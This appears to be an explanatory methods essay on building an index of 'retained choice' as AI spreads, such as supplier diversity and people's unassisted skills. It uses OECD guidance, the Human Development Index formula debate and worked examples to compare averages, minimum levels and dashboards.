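The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out ten steps, five of which matter most.

| Step | What the builder does | A judgement it requires here |
|---|---|---|
| Choose | Defines the concept and picks indicators that fit it | Whether more frontier developers is a gain, since it helps buyers but makes a pause harder |
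| Scale | Converts each indicator to a common range, such as 0 to 1 | Which real values count as 0 and as 1 |
| Weight | Decides how much each indicator counts | How much lost skill a wider choice of suppliers is worth |
| Combine | Averages the scores, multiplies them or takes the lowest | Whether strength in one area can make up for collapse in another |
| Test | Changes the earlier choices and recalculates | Which alternatives are reasonable enough to try |

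Scaling looks technical but can change a score a great deal. A common formula is:

score = (value − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If one developer scores 0 and ten score 1, five developers score 0.44 on a linear scale and 0.70 on a logarithmic one. The logarithmic score is higher because going from one developer to two counts as much as going from five to ten. That scale is easier to defend, since a second supplier gives customers their first alternative. The limits should also stay fixed. Resetting them each year to the best and worst countries could hide a worldwide decline, a flaw that the World Bank's governance scores had until 2025.

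With no national figure for delegated decisions, the builder would also have to estimate one or leave the indicator out. Filling the gap with the average of the other four scores would not change the arithmetic mean, so the index would appear to contain five indicators but have data for only four.

The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", and that includes equal weights. Statistical methods don't remove the judgement. Principal components analysis, which looks for patterns in how indicators move together, gives little weight to an indicator that moves on its own. Unassisted tests are worth having partly because their scores can collapse while everything else improves, but this method would give them little weight for that very reason. Experts can instead divide a fixed number of points among the indicators. This works for up to about ten or twelve indicators, but the experts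 may give the most points to whatever seems most urgent that year.

### Whether strength can make up for collapse

The scores below are invented. The scales for concentration and delegation are reversed so that a higher score always means more retained choice. A real index would also need separate scores for state capacity and democracy.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Independent frontier developers | 0.6 | 0.9 |
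| Spread of compute among owners | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| State capacity and democracy | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Decisions that people still make | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unassisted tests | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **0.60** | **0.60** |
| **Geometric mean** | **0.60** | **0.54** |
| **Minimum** | **0.5** | **0.2** |

The arithmetic mean of the five scores treats a point lost in one area as equal to a point gained in any other, however low the first score has fallen. Here gains of 0.3 and 0.1 cancel a loss of 0.4, so the index shows no change for the year. But an extra AI supplier doesn't help a town whose automatic controls have failed and whose operators no longer know how to set the valves.

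The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product of the five scores, so it responds to proportional changes. The unassisted score fell to a third of its earlier level. To offset that, the growth factors of the other scores would have had to multiply to 3, but they multiplied to only 1.8 (1.5 × 1.2). A given increase also raises the geometric mean most when it goes to the lowest score. In year two, raising the unassisted score by 0.1 would add about 0.05 to the index, while raising the developer score by 0.1 would add about 0.01. Under the arithmetic mean, either would add 0.02.

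High scores can still offset a low one under the geometric mean, though less easily. If the developer score had reached 1.0 and the compute score 0.9, the index would have returned to 0.60 even with the unassisted score still at 0.2.

Only the minimum prevents high scores from offsetting a low one. But it can miss declines in the other scores: if the lowest of five scores is 0.2, the index stays at 0.2 even if the other four also fall to 0.2. The minimum also depends on a single measurement, so one badly run test can determine the index.

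### What happened when the Human Development Index changed its formula

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, since 1990. The index used the arithmetic mean until 2010, when it switched to the geometric mean. UNDP's *Technical note 1. Calculating the Human Development Index* explains that the change answered a serious criticism of the old formula, under which an equal gain in another dimension could fully offset a loss in one. The change lowered scores more for countries with more uneven development. China's three scores of 0.847, 0.589 and 0.584, for example, give 0.663 under the new formula and would have given 0.673 under the old one.

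Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, defend the new formula as a compromise between the arithmetic mean and the minimum. They argue that people can make up for some weaknesses, but that education has little relevance to someone who is starving. They acknowledge that if any dimension is at its lowest possible value, the whole index falls to zero, whatever the other dimensions' values.

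*Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion 2011) calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's index unchanged if life expectancy fell by a year. The amount was about $9,000 in the richest countries and $0.51 in Zimbabwe. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's average income by 52 cents and shortened lives by a year would therefore have raised its index.

This happened because UNDP had set the income floor at $163, Zimbabwe's own figure for 2008, so the country's income score was close to zero. When a score is near zero, a tiny gain is proportionally large. The same would happen in an index of retained choice. If the unassisted score were 0.01, raising it to 0.02 would make up for halving the compute score from 0.6 to 0.3. Anyone building an index with a geometric mean therefore has to set the floors carefully and publish the trade-offs they imply.

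The dispute was partly about Africa, where many scores fell. NYU DRI's *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) defended the new index, arguing that critics should judge a method by its principles, not by whether they like its conclusions. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, agreed that perfect substitution had been a flaw but replied that other formulas could fix it with less objectionable trade-offs. Ravallion's argument is stronger, because the trade-offs are among the index's principles and most readers can judge them only when they are expressed in dollars and years.

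In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion (2011) raises a wider objection to "mashup indices", whose producers are free to choose the components and weights, limited only by the available data. Gross domestic product is different because market prices supply its weights. No theory supplies weights for retained choice, so a single index of it would be a mashup. Ravallion wants producers of such indices to state the trade-offs, test the results and explain what the total adds to its parts, but doesn't conclude that the indices should be abandoned.

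### When one indicator changes the meaning of another

Adding scores assumes that the contribution of each doesn't depend on the others. The OECD handbook gives a counterexample from air pollution, citing laboratory experiments in which acidifying substances did substantially more harm to plants in combination than the sum of their separate effects.

State capacity and the choice of suppliers interact in a similar way. A government may have excellent officials, but if all their systems come from one company, they can't carry out a decision that the company refuses to support. Two countries could both average 0.45 on these indicators, the first with 0.8 for capacity and 0.1 for suppliers, and the second with 0.5 and 0.4. If capacity is usable only to the extent that alternatives exist, multiplying the scores describes the countries better than averaging them, and gives 0.08 and 0.20. Another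 0.1 for capacity would then raise the first country's result by only 0.01, while another 0.1 for suppliers would raise it by 0.08.

Multiplying indicators can't handle every interaction, because an increase in one indicator can be good in one situation and bad in another. A government with legal authority over all three frontier developers can halt the whole frontier. If five more start up abroad, buyers have eight suppliers, but the government can halt only three of them. For a country that never had authority over any developer, the five newcomers are mostly a gain. No fixed weight on the number of developers, positive or negative, suits both countries. It is better to use the developer count only to measure options, and to record separately the share of frontier developers a government can halt.

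Combining indicators can also count one problem twice when two of them share a cause. For example, a shortage of memory chips could push smaller developers off the frontier and concentrate compute among the largest owners. If the shortage lowered each indicator's score by 0.2, an equally weighted average of five indicators would fall by 0.08, as much as if the score for unassisted skills alone had fallen by 0.4.

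Correlation alone is not enough reason to drop an indicator. In an index of business technology that the OECD discusses, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet they arguably measured different things. Someone building an index can ask whether either indicator could change without the other. For example, developers can leave the frontier because they lack staff while compute stays where it is, so indicators of both are worth including, perhaps with one shared weight.

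An average can also count the same loss twice when one change causes another later. If people hand over decisions in 2027 and have lost the skill to make them by 2030, the average counts the loss once in each year. A dashboard would show the handover as a warning of the loss of skill.

### Averages over places and people

A global index also has to combine countries. In the next example, the score is the share of public services that could switch between at least two independent AI suppliers.

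| | Population | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 600 million | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Countries B, C, D and E | 100 million each | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Average weighted by population** | | **0.50** | **0.50** |
| **Average with countries equal** | | **0.50** | **0.30** |

The population-weighted average stays at 0.50 (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2) while four of the five countries lose more than half their access. Weighting countries equally would show the loss, but it would also give four tiny states together four times the weight of a huge one. The simplest remedy is to publish, beside any average, how many countries' scores fell and how many people live in them, which here is 80% of the countries and 40% of the people.

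UNDP has a more formal method. Its inequality-adjusted index reduces each average according to how unequally people share in it:

adjusted average = average × (1 − A), where A = 1 − (geometric mean / arithmetic mean)

If everyone has their country's score, the geometric mean across people in year two is 0.7^0.6 × 0.2^0.4, or 0.42. The adjusted average therefore falls from 0.50 to 0.42 and now reflects at least part of the change.

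UNDP notes that its adjustment misses overlapping disadvantages because the data on health, education and income come from different surveys. The same gap matters when measuring retained choice. If 20% of towns have no second supplier and 20% have too few operators, these could be the same towns, which would be in serious danger, or different towns, which would each have something to fall back on. Only records that cover both facts for the same town can show which is the case.

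The order of the calculation also matters. If one country scores 0.9 for suppliers and 0.1 for skills, and another scores the reverse, averaging each indicator across the countries first gives 0.5 for both indicators. The minimum is then 0.5, although neither country has those scores. Taking each country's minimum first gives 0.1 for both countries, and so an average of 0.1.

### An index, a dashboard or minimum levels

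Governments are having much the same argument about how to measure economic progress. United Nations member states asked for a limited set of indicators to complement gross domestic product, and in response the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) proposes a dashboard of 31. According to the United Nations (2026), people still disagree on whether the dashboard should have no headline number, a few, or a single composite index.

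| Form | What it lets a decision-maker do | What it reports for year two | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single index | Get public attention and compare many places quickly | No change, or a fall to 0.54 | Doesn't show what to repair |
| Dashboard | Match each remedy to its problem | Two gains, one large loss, two unchanged | Officials can quote only the gains |
| Minimum levels | Start a response that people agreed beforehand | One failure, if every score must reach 0.4 | Ignores change on either side of the level |

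The index is least useful for deciding how to spend money. Ravallion gives the example of a government that can offer each district either cash or better services. Some districts lack income and others lack services, and the government can't work out from a combined poverty score which to send where. Likewise, a country with one supplier and skilled staff needs something different from a country with five suppliers and nobody who can work without them, though both might score 0.5.

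A single score also lets governments raise it by improving whatever is easiest. A cabinet minister told Ravallion that a few simple legal changes had markedly raised the country's rank in Doing Business, though the minister did not expect them to significantly affect its development.

Dashboards avoid this but are harder to read. Specialists can use the Financial Stability Board's dashboard of indicators for banks, but a member of parliament with ten minutes may look for one familiar figure. The OECD handbook rightly lists ease of interpretation among the main advantages of an index. A dashboard for parliament should therefore be short, and it should keep the same indicators in the same order every year so that its publishers can't move bad news to the last page.

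Minimum levels need no common scale and no weights, an advantage that gets little attention. The water town's minimum is 12 people who can run the plant rather than a score of 0.4, so anyone can understand it, argue with it and check it against the shift roster. UNDP's Multidimensional Poverty Index shows how to summarise many such levels. It checks each household against ten minimums, such as having electricity and having a member with at least five years of schooling, and counts the household as poor if the minimums it misses make up about a third or more of the total weight. A ministry could similarly publish how many towns fail one minimum, how many fail two, and which ones. This count would need weights only if the ministry wanted some failures to count more than others.

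Choosing the minimum levels still requires a value judgement. A sharp cutoff can also mislead, since a town with 11 operators is hardly worse off than one that just meets a minimum of 12. Using more indicators also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of five indicators has a 10% chance of failing by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, there is about a 41% chance that at least one will do so. If an indicator's margin of error includes its minimum, researchers should therefore measure it again before declaring a failure.

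For retained choice, the best of the three approaches is a short dashboard with a minimum level for each indicator, checked separately in each place. A complete collapse of skills calls for a response regardless of the number of developers, but an average lets growth in that number offset the collapse. A composite index can still help draw attention to the dashboard, provided that its producer also publishes how easily its result changes.

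### Testing how often the direction reverses

A high correlation between two differently weighted versions of an index is weak evidence that the weights hardly matter, though producers often cite it as such. The World Bank allocated cheap loans to poor countries using a version of its policy ratings that gave extra weight to governance, and that version had a 0.96 correlation with the equally weighted one. Ravallion estimated that the extra weight nevertheless raised the allocations of 16 of 77 countries by at least 20%, and cut those of 15 others by at least 20%.

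The rule for combining indicators can matter even more. The OECD's worked example is an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. With the same data and equal weights, South Korea ranked fifth when the index used an arithmetic mean and sixteenth when it used a geometric mean.

People who watch retained choice mostly want to know whether things are getting better or worse, so the test should report how often that answer changes. The OECD describes a simple way to draw random weights, which a builder can use like this:

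1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each indicator, and divide each by their total, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Calculate the index for both years with those weights.
3. Record whether it rose or fell.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and report the share of rises and falls.

For the five invented scores, the weighted arithmetic mean rises in 50% of draws of the weights and falls in 50%, so its direction depends on which weights are chosen. The weighted geometric mean falls in about 73% of draws and rises in 27%. If all five scores fell in a year, both means would fall in every draw.

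The builder should also leave out one indicator at a time. Without the unassisted tests, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Without the developer count, it falls from 0.60 to about 0.53. Changing the floors, the ceilings and the method of filling gaps one at a time shows which decision affects the result most and therefore needs the most justification.

Random weights include some that nobody would defend, such as giving unassisted tests almost no weight, so it helps to consider only weights that people would accept. If people agree only that unassisted tests deserve at least as much weight as the developer count and at least as much as the spread of compute, the arithmetic mean can't rise in year two and the geometric mean always falls. They can therefore agree that year two was no improvement even if they disagree about the exact weights.
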